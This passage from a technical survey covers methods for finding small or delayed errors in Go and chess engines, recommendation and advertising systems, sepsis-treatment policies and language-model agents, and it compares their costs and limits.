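Here p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For win rates of 50% and 51%, n is about 39,000 games per version.

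A blind spot can lower a program's overall win rate by much less than one percentage point. Suppose it comes up in one game in 200 and lowers the chance of winning that game from 95% to 45%. The overall win rate then falls by a quarter of a percentage point, and detecting that drop takes about 630,000 games per version. If the testers already know the position, 20 games per version starting from it would usually be enough.

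Pairing the games also reduces the number. Both versions play from the same starting position, with the same colour and against the same opponent. If the position largely decides the result, both versions usually win or both lose, and those pairs cancel out. Only pairs with different results carry information. If their share is d, the number of pairs needed is about:

7.84 × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

Two unrelated games between equal players have different results half the time, so the test again needs 39,000 pairs. If only 10% of pairs differ, 7,800 pairs are enough, and if 2% differ, 1,600 are enough. Fewer pairs differ when the games start from late positions, but the result then applies only to the kinds of position the testers chose.

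Playing the two versions of the program against each other takes about 20,000 games in total. But related versions often share blind spots, and neither steers the game towards positions that expose them. Two KataGo networks that both misjudge encircled groups could play thousands of games without either losing because of that error.

### Checking moves with a longer search

A more direct test compares each move in a game with the result of a longer search. It first has to exclude slack moves, which give up points in a game the player is already winning. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) used KataGo at 1,000 visits per position to check moves by human professionals and AI players, and counted any move that lost more than 3 points as an error. The AI players had an error rate of 21%, more than four times the professionals' rate, because of slack moves. In positions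 where the result was still undecided, the AI players' error rate was 2.1%, less than half the professionals' rate.

The 3-point threshold also excludes every error of one or two points. A lower threshold would include them, but KataGo's estimates at 1,000 visits may be wrong by that much, so some of the apparent errors would be errors in the estimates.

A longer search can miss a blind spot because it relies on the same network and can repeat its mistakes, as KataGo's does with encircled groups. Checking with a different program helps only if that program makes different errors, and Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also misjudge these groups.

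Exact solvers avoid this problem but handle only simple positions. The endgame tests by Husna and Müller required separate fights with clear borders. The solvers in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* have solved 83 full-board problems, but each is only about whether one side can make a group safe.

### Adding harmless stones

Another approach looks for positions where a change that should not matter makes the program go wrong. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from real Go games and added one or two stones. Their method has three steps:

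1. A stronger program, the examiner, evaluates the original position. Lan and colleagues used KataGo with 800 visits. They skip the position if the program under test already disagrees with the examiner by more than 15 percentage points.
2. The method adds stones inside either side's territory. A stone counts as harmless if it changes the examiner's estimated chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points compared with a pass.
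3. The program under test evaluates the new position. It fails if its estimate is at least 50 percentage points from the examiner's, or if it picks a move that costs at least 50 points by the examiner's estimate.

A single game gives about 600,000 altered positions, too many for the examiner to search. But if the harmless stones change the examiner's estimate by at most 10 points, and the tested program's estimate of the altered position is wrong by at least 50, then that estimate must differ from the examiner's original one by at least 40. Checking for this difference first requires no new examiner search and rules out more than 99% of the candidates.

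In one position, KataGo with 50 visits correctly chose E1, which kills a white group. After the researchers added stones at B19 and P1, far from the fight, it chose E11, which saves four black stones but gives up the much larger gain from killing the white group.

The method found such failures in more than 90% of games with the raw networks of four Go programs. The table shows KataGo's results with search on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games.

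| KataGo's visits | Games with a badly wrong value | Games with a losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These rates are high for errors that amateurs can recognise, but 50 visits is a very short search. The researchers also show an error made with 100 visits, but doubling the visits from 25 to 50 cut both rates by about a third. Many of the errors might therefore disappear at the thousands of visits KataGo uses in serious play, and they would then not count as blind spots under the search test.

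Some of the errors come from the order of moves rather than the stones on the board. KataGo's network receives the most recent moves as an input, and the added stones replace those moves in the input. When Lan and colleagues averaged the network's priors over two move orders, the success rate of the one-stone attack on its moves fell from 84% to 58%.

Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples and quickly confirmed that the added stones were harmless in 90% of them. They recognised every losing move made by a raw network as a mistake, but only 70% of the losing moves made with search.

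The method can't find small errors because it ignores any under 50 percentage points. It can find an error involving a delayed benefit only if the examiner detects that benefit, and the examiner's network may make the same mistake as the program under test. To reduce that risk, Lan and colleagues make the examiner consider the move that was best before they added the stones.

### Positions that should have equal values

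A consistency test requires only a rule about which positions must have the same value, so it works without a stronger program. If a program gives two such positions values that differ by x, at least one of the values is wrong by x/2 or more, even if nobody knows the correct value.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied four rules to Leela Chess Zero with 400 visits per position. They used 200,000 artificial positions for the first rule and 400,000 positions from a database of games for each of the others. The table gives the share of positions in which the two values, on the scale from −1 to +1, differed by more than each amount.

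| Rule | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling changes nothing | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's recommended move keeps the value about the same | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move keeps the value the same | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides' positions changes nothing | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

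Large failures are rare but can decide a game. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0% because White could now force mate.

Fluri and colleagues found that eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. They also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the positions with the largest inconsistencies. At 1,600 visits, it raised the share of differences above 0.75 from 0.01% to between 0.08% and 0.2%. Small differences became less common, so the algorithm was finding worse errors, not just more of them.

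A program can pass these tests and still misjudge positions. If it overrates an encircled group in the same way in every orientation, rotating the board will not reveal the error.

The recommended-move test is the most useful for delayed errors, because repeating it follows the program's plan forward until the program's estimate changes. But the test won't reach the opponent's refutation if the program never predicts it. In the cyclic attack, for example, checking one move ahead would show no conflict until shortly before the capture.

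Small errors are harder to find this way. Leela's values differ by more than 0.05 in about a fifth of positions under two of the rules, so a real difference of 0.02 between two moves would not stand out. A rule that specifies a small difference exactly might work better. For example, entering either of two identical corridors in opposite corners of a Go board must be worth the same if the rest of the board is symmetrical.

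### Disagreement between the policy and value networks

The policy network and value network can also contradict each other. The training loss rewards each for being accurate but does not require them to agree. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, measured the disagreement by turning the values into a second set of move probabilities:

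q(a) = exp(v(a)) / Σ exp(v(b))

Here v(a) is the estimated value, for the player to move, of the position after move a, and the sum covers all legal moves. If p(a) is the policy's probability for the move, the disagreement is:

D = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a))

D is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and increases as they diverge.

Researchers trained AlphaZero-style programs on small games with known solutions. Their tic-tac-toe program played perfectly, yet in some positions its policy picked a winning move while its value network confidently predicted a loss. The value errors were largest in positions that had rarely or never come up in training, and search hid them during play.

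More such positions were found by having programs play 100,000 games against themselves, always making the move that the search rated least likely to be right. The value network was badly wrong in 10,241 late positions in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. On the 4×4 board, three separately trained programs all misjudged the same positions, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed those errors.

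Disagreement between the policy and the values is only a rough guide to error. If all seven moves in a Connect Four position win and the policy puts its whole probability on one of them, D is log 7, or about 1.95, although neither network is wrong. That is about twice the average D of 0.975 in the misjudged Connect Four positions. A version that Grupen and colleagues trained from random starting positions had the most accurate values of any they tested, but its policy and values disagreed more than those of the ordinary program.

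The measure is also nearly useless for small value gaps. If two moves have values of 0.51 and 0.50, q gives them probabilities of 50.25% and 49.75%, so D is almost the same whichever move the policy prefers. D can reveal a blind spot for a delayed benefit only if one of the two networks detects the benefit. It could flag the Nim-like chess position in which Leela's two networks favoured different moves, but it might miss the gift attack on KataGo, where both networks make the same mistake.

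### Searching again from later positions

KataGo's opening books for small boards use a slower method that can find errors that are both small and delayed. A book is a large stored tree of moves and their values. As KataGo's description of the books explains, the program repeats these steps:

1. It selects positions in the tree, based on how important and how uncertain they are.
2. It runs a full search from each one, treating moves already in the book as illegal, and adds the best remaining move.
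3. It bans that move as well and runs a shorter search to see how promising the rest are.

New results change the values of the earlier positions that lead to them. For example, a refutation found by a search ten moves into a line can correct the book's rating of the line's first move.

Because the preferred moves are banned, good moves with low priors get visits that would normally go to more popular ones. The 7×7 books used about 15,000 visits for the full search and 7,500 for the shorter one, while the 9×9 books used up to 500,000.

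KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) gives an example of a small, delayed error. Black has two moves that are equally good under Japanese rules. Under Chinese rules, one of them lets White turn the left side of the board into a seki, a standoff in which neither player can safely capture the other, several moves later. Black then finishes 7 points ahead before komi instead of 9. Fair komi on this board is apparently 9, so losing those two points loses the game. KataGo's ordinary analysis misjudged this line, but expanding the opening book corrected the error.

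On 7×7, such corrections have not changed the main lines. On 8×8, some lines that still looked drawn after millions of visits turned out to be losses. The February 2026 books for 9×9 are about 70% larger than the previous version. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), some deep positions switched from winning to losing, but the author knew of no major opening whose evaluation had completely reversed.

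The post also describes a way to find out why two books evaluate a position differently. The reader plays Black's moves from the book that rates Black higher and White's moves from the other until the two evaluations converge. The moves just before that point usually contain the tactic that one book missed.

The books depend on the network that guides the searches. The developers first tried to build a 9×9 book in early 2023, but failed because the network's evaluations were too poor. That failure led to the separate 9×9 network, and KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* lists the failed book's positions among the starting points for its training games. Even the current books do not prove that any line is optimal. A full-sized board has far too many lines to cover in the same way, although the method could still check one opening or one fight.

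### Learning from human corrections

A program can use a person's corrections of its mistakes to predict where else it is likely to go wrong. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2018) tested this on two simple video games. In their version of FlappyBird, a bird has to fly between pipes. Flying high is dangerous near some copper pipes, but the agent cannot tell copper from steel.

A supervisor either corrects the agent as it plays or demonstrates good play. This feedback can give conflicting labels to positions that look the same to the agent. For example, flying high is fine near steel but dangerous near copper, and the agent can't tell the two apart. A statistical model estimates how reliable the labels are and combines them. A second model learns to predict blind spots in positions the supervisor has not seen. When the agent plays again, it asks for help wherever that model predicts a blind spot.

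The table shows the results in FlappyBird with a lenient supervisor, who objects only to serious mistakes.

| What the agent learned from | Average reward | How often it asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, with the supervisor reviewing any differences | −373 | 5% |
| Demonstrations alone | −186 | 23% |
| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Nothing, and it always asks | 13 | 100% |

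Corrections worked best because they came from the agent's own mistakes. A good demonstrator flies low near copper pipes, so demonstrations don't show what happens on the dangerous path. With reviewed demonstrations, the agent did worse than with no help at all. The supervisor had marked the early positions as safe, so the agent rarely asked for help.

The supervisor in these tests was a program with accurate values for every action. Human Go players have no such values, and few people could reliably correct KataGo's errors of a point or two. But people can correct errors that are obvious to them, such as KataGo's failure to save an encircled group.

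KataGo's developers use human corrections less formally. In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, David Wu, posting as lightvector, asked players to send him game files with corner sequences that the program misjudged. KataGo then starts some training games from those positions and learns to evaluate them by playing them out. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes "hint" positions, in which the search has to look more deeply at a surprising move that may be good. KataGo adopts the suggestion only if the move does well, which protects the program from some human errors.

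Developers can also concentrate training on one difficult position. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a version of KataGo trained on problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a classic collection of very hard Go problems. About 58% of its training games started from later positions, taken from human solutions and the program's own preferred lines. The developers were not sure the program could learn the problem from the beginning, because large fights and unusual shapes were known weaknesses.

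### Which methods find small or delayed errors

None of these methods reliably finds errors that are both small and delayed on a full-sized Go board. Exact solvers and opening books come closest, but they work only on simple positions or small boards. A practical approach would use the tests that need less computation to choose suspicious positions, then build a small book around each one, preferably with a differently trained network.

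| Method | What it needs | Small errors | Delayed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match results | Tens of thousands of games | Only with very many games | Only if an opponent exploits them |
| Longer search | More computing time | Down to the search's own error | If the search reaches the benefit |
| Exact solver | Simple positions | Yes | Yes |
| Trained adversary | A lot of computing power | Only if they decide games | Yes |
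| Harmless stones | A stronger program | No | If the stronger program sees the benefit |
| Consistency tests | A rule about equal values | Rarely | If the program's own line reaches the benefit |
| Policy–value disagreement | Both networks' outputs | No | If one network recognises the benefit |
| Opening book | A small board or a narrow set of lines | Yes, but without proof | Yes, within the book |
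| Human corrections | Someone who recognises the error | Rarely | If the person foresees the benefit |

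## Recommendation, advertising and treatment policies

Learned systems also choose which articles a website shows and which treatments a hospital gives. No exact solver exists for either task. An opening book can correct an error about a Go move because the program can return to the position and try another, but a website can't show the same person a different article at the same moment, and a hospital can't return a patient to their earlier condition to try a different treatment.

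The comparison with games holds only if the system learns its estimates of value from data, the options are close in value, and the benefits arrive late. Recommendation, advertising and the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, broadly meet these conditions. Defining success is also a bigger problem in these fields than in games. The rules of Go define winning, but a company or hospital has to choose its own measure, which may leave out something it cares about.

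### Clicks that cost later visits

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe how large platforms order the items they show. The core of the algorithm predicts what a user will do with each item, such as click or comment, multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a platform has to choose between two items:

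| Per 1,000 showings | Sensational headline | Useful article |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 120 | 100 |
| Later visits gained or lost | −5 | +5 |
| Total, if a later visit is worth three clicks | 105 | 115 |

A system trained to maximise clicks will show the headline. It may predict clicks perfectly and so have no blind spot about them, in which case the fault lies in the target its designers chose. A system trained to maximise the total in the last row might still choose the headline because it underestimated later visits. That error could be a blind spot if it recurred across sensational headlines.

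The same ranking system can have both problems. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the predictions used in ranking from the one- to two-week measurements companies use to decide whether to launch a change, and both from company goals such as the number of daily users. A ranking system can maximise clicks as intended while the company wrongly expects those clicks to bring people back. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its target, which had been clicks alone. It reported fewer clicks in the short term and higher user retention in the long term.

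Predicted clicks and similar reactions are still useful. Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer items a day than other users.

### Long-term holdbacks

A long-term holdback keeps a random group of users on the old version for months or years after others receive a change. It is the closest equivalent to playing a game out to the end. Cunningham and colleagues describe the first two cases below, and *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes the third.

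| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking | Items seen up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdback group after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after a year |

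In each case a short test would have favoured the wrong version. But these striking examples from company documents and accounts don't show how often such reversals happen. Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, most of whom considered reversals rare. The exceptions were mainly changes to content quality, prices and aggressive charging in games. Microsoft could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant effect became significant in the opposite direction. The participants warned that systematic public evidence is scarce and that teams usually stop experiments with very large effects early.

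With holdbacks, some users miss improvements and engineers have to maintain the old version. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) reports that Facebook also keeps a group that receives none of the changes it tests. A company can use such a group to measure the combined effect of many changes, but not to find out which of them helped.

### Google's advertising experiments

An extra advertisement brings in revenue at once, but people who see poor ads may learn to ignore later ones, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how they measured it in search.

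Running an ordinary test for longer did not work, because seasons and other updates changed the immediate effect of the ads, and even small changes could hide the slower change in users' behaviour. The researchers therefore showed one group the new ads for about three months, then showed both groups identical ads. Any remaining difference had to come from what users had learned.

This design gave no results until the treatment ended, so they added a second group that received the new ads for only one day. They redrew this group at random each day from a large pool of browsers that otherwise received the old ads. Each day, both this group and the long-exposed group saw the new ads, so comparing them isolated the effect of past exposure.

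Users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve:

change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

L is the final change and τ sets how fast it happens. Suppose a new ad layout raises clicks by 3% at once, but users' willingness to click eventually falls by 5%, with τ equal to 60 days. After two weeks the net effect is still about +2%. It turns negative in the eighth week and settles near −2%.

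*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads users had already seen or clicked drove the change. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for the long-term effect. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, which the researchers say benefited both users and the business.

A later experiment at Pandora, a music-streaming service, supports the general finding. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to the amount of advertising as a one-month test would have suggested. The shorter test would have found the right direction of the effect, but underestimating its size this much is enough to make a company choose too many ads.

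### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Most platforms can't wait 21 months for each decision. They can instead use a surrogate index, which predicts a late outcome from early measurements. A company first uses past data to estimate:

index(s, x) = average late outcome for users with early behaviour s and background x

It then runs a short experiment and compares the average index in the two groups. Like a value network at the end of a search, the index replaces an unobserved future with a learned estimate.

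*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The experiment must assign users fairly, the change must affect the late outcome only through the early measurements, and the relationship between early and late outcomes must be the same in the past data and the experiment. The last two can easily fail. Suppose past users who clicked once more per week were 2 percentage points more likely to be active two months later, mainly because they had more free time. If sensational headlines add half a click per week, the index predicts a gain of 1 point. But the headlines do not give anyone more free time, so retention may fall instead. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) uses the term "surrogate paradox" for this outcome, in which early engagement rises but retention falls.

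The surrogate index did well in a large test at Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of data from 200 experiments to predict the results after 63 days. The predictions and the actual results agreed on whether a change had a significant effect about 95% of the time. This figure makes the index look somewhat better than it is, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so a rule that never predicted an effect would have been right about 79% of the time. The 63-day outcome was also an average that included the first 14 days, which made agreement more likely.

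Of the changes that would have launched under the index, 79% were also successes on the 63-day data, and none was significantly harmful. But the index identified only 65% of the successful changes. Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing makes up for this, since about 53% more experiments would recover the lost gains. This assumes that the index would identify a similar share of successes in the additional tests. If it mostly misses changes whose benefits come late, more short tests will keep missing them. Zhang and colleagues do not report which changes it missed, and some of the misses may be noise.

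Choosing the right early measurements can still help. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers to target. A policy trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. But after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue.

### Recent systems that rank for later value

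Many recent systems replace or supplement clicks with signals that are closer to lasting value. Pinterest's *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) predicts whether users will come back to items they save. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited items rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. Retention arrives too late to credit to particular recommendations, so *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) uses events later in a user's activity as rewards. It reports gains in retention. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trains on users' answers about their satisfaction and reports improvements in satisfaction and watch time.

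"Long-term" often means quite a short time in this research. The questionnaire study measured retention over seven days. *RecoMind* (2025) optimised the value of a whole viewing session and raised "long watches", defined as those of at least ten seconds, by 15.81%. None of these results rules out a reversal like Facebook's, which appeared somewhere between one month and two years.

Gains in retention can also be tiny. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a rise of 0.021% in weekly retention on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, in a test on 20% of its users. Suppose 80% of users return each week and a change adds 0.02 percentage points. By the sample-size formula used earlier for matches, detecting this effect takes about 63 million users in each group, so small platforms cannot realistically detect it. According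 to the paper, such a gain reflects millions of additional active users, but 0.02% of even a billion users is only 200,000.

### Learning to treat sepsis

Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They adjust the doses repeatedly, but may not know for weeks whether the patient will survive. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a program on hospital records to recommend doses. The program sorts each four-hour period of a patient's stay into one of 750 states and chooses among 25 combinations of doses. Its reward is +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise.

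AlphaZero can try an unlikely move in self-play and learn from the result, but a program trained on medical records can learn only from the treatments doctors chose. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found that policies learned from such data tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because the data contained hardly any examples of minimal treatment for these patients, the program rated it as possibly better.

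This error resembles a blind spot because it affects a recognisable kind of patient. More records of the same kind would not necessarily correct it, just as a longer search does not correct an error that the value network makes in every position.

### Why old data say little about new policies

Researchers can't ethically test an unproven policy on patients, so they estimate its value from the records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. The usual method, importance sampling, gives each patient a weight:

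weight = product over all steps of (probability of the treatment under the new policy / probability under the doctors' policy)

A common version then divides the sum of the weighted outcomes by the sum of the weights. If the new policy recommends exactly one treatment at each decision, a single disagreement with the doctors makes that patient's weight zero and removes the patient from the estimate.

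The number of usable patients therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose the records cover 3,855 patients, as in Gottesman and colleagues' test data, and doctors choose the recommended treatment 70% of the time at each step.

| Treatment decisions | Patients who match throughout | Weight of each match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,699 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 926 | 4.2 |
| 13 | 37 | 103 |
| 20 | 3 | 1,253 |

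On average, only 25 patients in the real data received treatment that matched the learned policy. They stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, so they were also unusual. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

One version of the method ranked a policy of giving neither treatment highest, because it evaluated that policy only on patients who had not needed treatment. A learned model of the patients avoids the matching problem, but its predictions can be too optimistic. With Gottesman and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95, a policy that saved everyone would score about 51 over an average stay. Their model predicted about 70 for the learned policy, a score that would require no deaths and stays about half the average length.

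### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues noticed the same anomaly in the original study, where giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They built their own version of the program, which recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. They argued that the evaluation ignores difficult cases in which the program and the doctors disagree, and that rewarding only survival prevents the program from learning how the drugs affect blood pressure.

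Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug score resulted from keeping only the healthiest patients. They said their own program could not be benefiting from the same bias because it gave higher doses of vasopressors than doctors did. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used different data and a different model, and had shown only one patient.

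The objection to the single patient is fair. The explanation of the no-drug score is also correct, but it confirms that the method can give a bad policy a high score. A program that recommends more drugs does not have that exact bias, though unrecorded differences between patients could still raise its score.

The two groups also disagreed about which outcome the program should target. Blood pressure responds within minutes, so a program can learn about it much more easily than about survival. But Komorowski and colleagues cite trials in which improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse survival. Rewarding these measures would make the estimates easier but might optimize for the wrong outcome, as with clicks. Komorowski and colleagues also said their program was far from ready for clinical use.

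### Sepsis policies since then

Later work has confirmed the evaluation problem. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment that used simulated patients, so the researchers could compute the true outcomes of any policy. When they hid patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning program, the standard evaluation methods overestimated how well its policy performed.

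Newer policies still depend on such methods. *Smart Imitator* reports an estimated mortality of 11.87% for its best policy, compared with 21.36% under doctors, but the effective sample size was 860 for its policy and 37,915 for the doctors' policy. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* uses a learned value function to score its policy for giving steroids. This avoids matching whole sequences of treatment, but the value function may be wrong wherever the policy departs from what doctors usually do. The reported score was 1.94 for the policy and 1.84 for doctors. The error ranges are narrow, but they do not account for errors in the value function.

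The most direct evidence on difficult choices comes from Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Their system uses data from similar past patients to estimate the risk of death under twelve treatment plans. They used weighted importance sampling to evaluate it on 6,928 patients.

| Patients | System's value minus doctors' value |
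|---|---|
| All | +2.97 |
| High overall severity | +2.37 |
| Many viable treatments | −1.70 |
| Widely varying viable treatments | −1.43 |
| Abnormal results in several organ systems | −2.98 |

The system's advantage disappeared in three kinds of complex case, although none of the negative values differs significantly from zero. One of these, having many viable treatments, is the nearest equivalent to a choice among close moves, but nobody knows how much the true values of those treatments differed. The drop compared with other patients was significant in the other two groups but not in this one.

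Sivaraman and colleagues then gave six complex cases to 228 critical care physicians. Those who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% without advice, but the study could not establish that the system improved their choices. Always following the advice would have been optimal only 31.8% of the time. Physicians often corrected poor advice by choosing a neighbouring dose, which a program acting alone could not have done. A panel of five sepsis experts decided which treatments were optimal, so the experiment measured agreement with specialists rather than survival.

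## Language-model agents and the models that grade them

A language-model agent writes text and also takes actions, such as placing orders or editing a program, and it reads each result before choosing its next step. Some of the most useful steps in a long job make no visible progress at first, such as trying an unfamiliar option, checking finished work, taking notes or keeping code easy to change. An agent that undervalued these steps would resemble a Go program that overlooks a quiet move.

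An agent might skip such a step because it misjudged the benefit or lost track of its situation. It might also have identified the benefit correctly and still not acted on it. A poor final result does not show which of these happened, so the most useful studies also examine what the agent wrote and did along the way.

### Settling on the best option so far

Exploring has a delayed benefit that is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent has 40 presses left on a panel of buttons, and the best button so far always gives a reward of 0.5. An untried button has a 20% chance of always giving 1 and otherwise gives nothing. Pressing it once gives 0.2 on average, which is 0.3 less than the best known button. But if it gives 1, the agent gains an extra 0.5 on each of the other 39 presses, or 19.5 in total. With a 20% chance of that happening, the average gain is 3.9, so trying the button is clearly right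 even though the next press will probably give less.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on 64 problems of this kind, each with noisy rewards and 50 presses. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger ones tried 65% when the models wrote out their reasoning first. They tried few new buttons after the first ten presses. With twenty buttons, the largest models tried only 45%.

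The researchers compared the models with UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard method that, like the tree-search rule, adds a bonus to options it has rarely tried. They told the largest model to write out this method, calculate each button's score and press the button with the best score. Its calculations gave the right button 87% of the time. When they did, the model pressed that button in only 21% of cases, and in 58% it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Not knowing the value of exploring cannot explain those choices. When the researchers had the largest model try every button once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB.

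The models are small and date from 2024. Low coverage is not always a mistake. With twenty buttons, the two larger models lost less reward than UCB over the 50 presses, because a game that short leaves little time to benefit from exploring.

### Running a simulated business

Agents that run a simulated business can fail for reasons other than undervaluing small or delayed benefits. In the shortest run that *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if deliveries for its vending machine had arrived before they had. It failed to stock the machine and eventually tried to close the business. In *AutoVend* (2026), where agents manage several machines and pay for each restocking visit, four of five agents did worse than a fixed inventory rule, but that result alone does not show why. *SidConArena* (2026) gives a more relevant example from a trading game. The agent's choices looked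 sensible on each turn, but it bought too little production capacity early on and scored poorly at the end.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces a more informative test, in which agents buy fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 simulated days. Each morning starts a new conversation, so the agent relies on its notes and the business records. It can protect customers from short deliveries with automatic emergency purchases, at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. The wholesaler pays for this protection immediately but benefits only weeks later. In some versions of the business, the wholesaler loses two-thirds of a customer's orders after three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short.

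The table compares the best and worst of 16 models with three programs that do not use a language model.

| Buyer | Average profit per 90 days |
|---|---|
| Solver that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Scripted expert | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 |

Only three models beat the fixed rule. The nine models that the researchers studied in detail all bought 5% to 42% less produce than the rule did. Much of the loss is immediate, because an empty shelf loses sales the same day, but the business records do not show it.

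The agents often did not act on their own notes. In 136 cases an agent wrote down a demand forecast, and in 107 of them it stocked less than 60% of that amount. GPT-6 Astra recorded that broccoli had sold out seven days in a row, but it kept ordering too little and ran out on nine of the next ten days.

In 323 runs, short deliveries could drive customers away. The agents linked falling orders to their own shortfalls in 69 of these runs, and they also protected every customer within three days in only 12 of those 69. These figures probably make the agents look somewhat worse than they were. The agents' notes are an incomplete record of their reasoning, and some agents had little left to correct because they had protected most customers early on.

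Agents can also spend too much on preventing future losses. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) compared agents in a 26-week supply task with a reference policy that receives the same information and updates its estimates by exact probability calculations. Two models scored below a simple restocking rule, yet they ran out of stock least often in weeks when they had correctly diagnosed a problem. The models' records suggest that their responses cost more than the losses they prevented.

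### Early code and later changes

Making code easy to change helps only if someone later changes it. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program and then extend it in several stages, without telling them what would come later. One task starts with a search tool for Python code and later adds five more programming languages. An agent that builds Python-specific logic into the whole program then has to rewrite much of it.

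The best of 15 models, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the 196 stages, and no model completed any of the 36 problems. Complexity also became more concentrated in a few functions in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 public software projects. The measure of concentration was the share of total weight in functions with more than ten independent paths, where a function's weight is its number of independent paths times the square root of its length.

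However, untidy code is not necessarily a serious mistake. When the researchers told GPT 5.5 to avoid bloated code, the share of such code fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but so did the proportion of stages it passed, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Any benefit of tidier code for later changes was too small or came too late to make up for this within three to eight stages.

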